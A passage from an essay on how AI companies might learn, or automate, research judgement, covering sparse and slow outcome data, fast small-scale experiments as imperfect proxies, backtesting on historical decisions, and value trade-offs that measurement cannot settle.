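Most research decisions inside an AI company have an outcome that can be measured. Suppose a manager has to choose between a new way of cleaning training data and a new network design. Six months later, the company can train a model with whichever one it pursued and see how much better the model is for the same compute. That improvement is as much an outcome measure as validation loss is.

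But it produces very few results. Suppose one research director's choices of direction work out 30% of the time and another's work out 40% of the time, a valuable difference. To detect it reliably, a company would need about 350 decisions from each director. At twenty major decisions a year, that takes nearly eighteen years, and the field would have changed greatly by then. A model learning from the same results would face the same shortage. It would also have results only for the directions someone pursued, so, like the typhoid doctor, it might never learn what would have happened otherwise.

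The company can get results sooner by running small experiments. If it can test a direction on a small model in a week, and run fifty such tests at once, it can collect 350 results in seven weeks. Karpathy's agent worked similarly, and he could carry over the changes it found on a small model to a larger one. But a small test can be a poor proxy for a large one, since some ideas only become useful at a size the company can rarely afford to try. A director, human or artificial, who learned only from week-long tests would come to prefer ideas that show benefits that quickly.

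A company could also use its records of research directions that people chose years ago and what came of them. It could give a model only the information available at the time and ask which projects would succeed. Because the outcomes are already known, the model could get feedback on thousands of decisions in a day. This would probably teach it something about research judgement. It would be least reliable for the boldest new ideas, which have no close equivalent in the records and may matter most.

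The main difficulty in learning which research will produce a more capable model is that results are slow and few. AI could reduce both problems by running more and better experiments, as far as compute allows. Human judgement about research isn't obviously safe from automation just because it can't be graded quickly, since human directors had to learn from the same few slow results.

However, measurements can't settle every part of the choice, whether they are fast or slow. A company might have to decide whether its next model should be better at mathematics, caring for the sick or refusing dangerous requests. It can test how well a model does each, but the scores can't determine how much each should count. If the company waits ten years, it will know more about the consequences of its decision, but people will still have to decide which ones they wanted.
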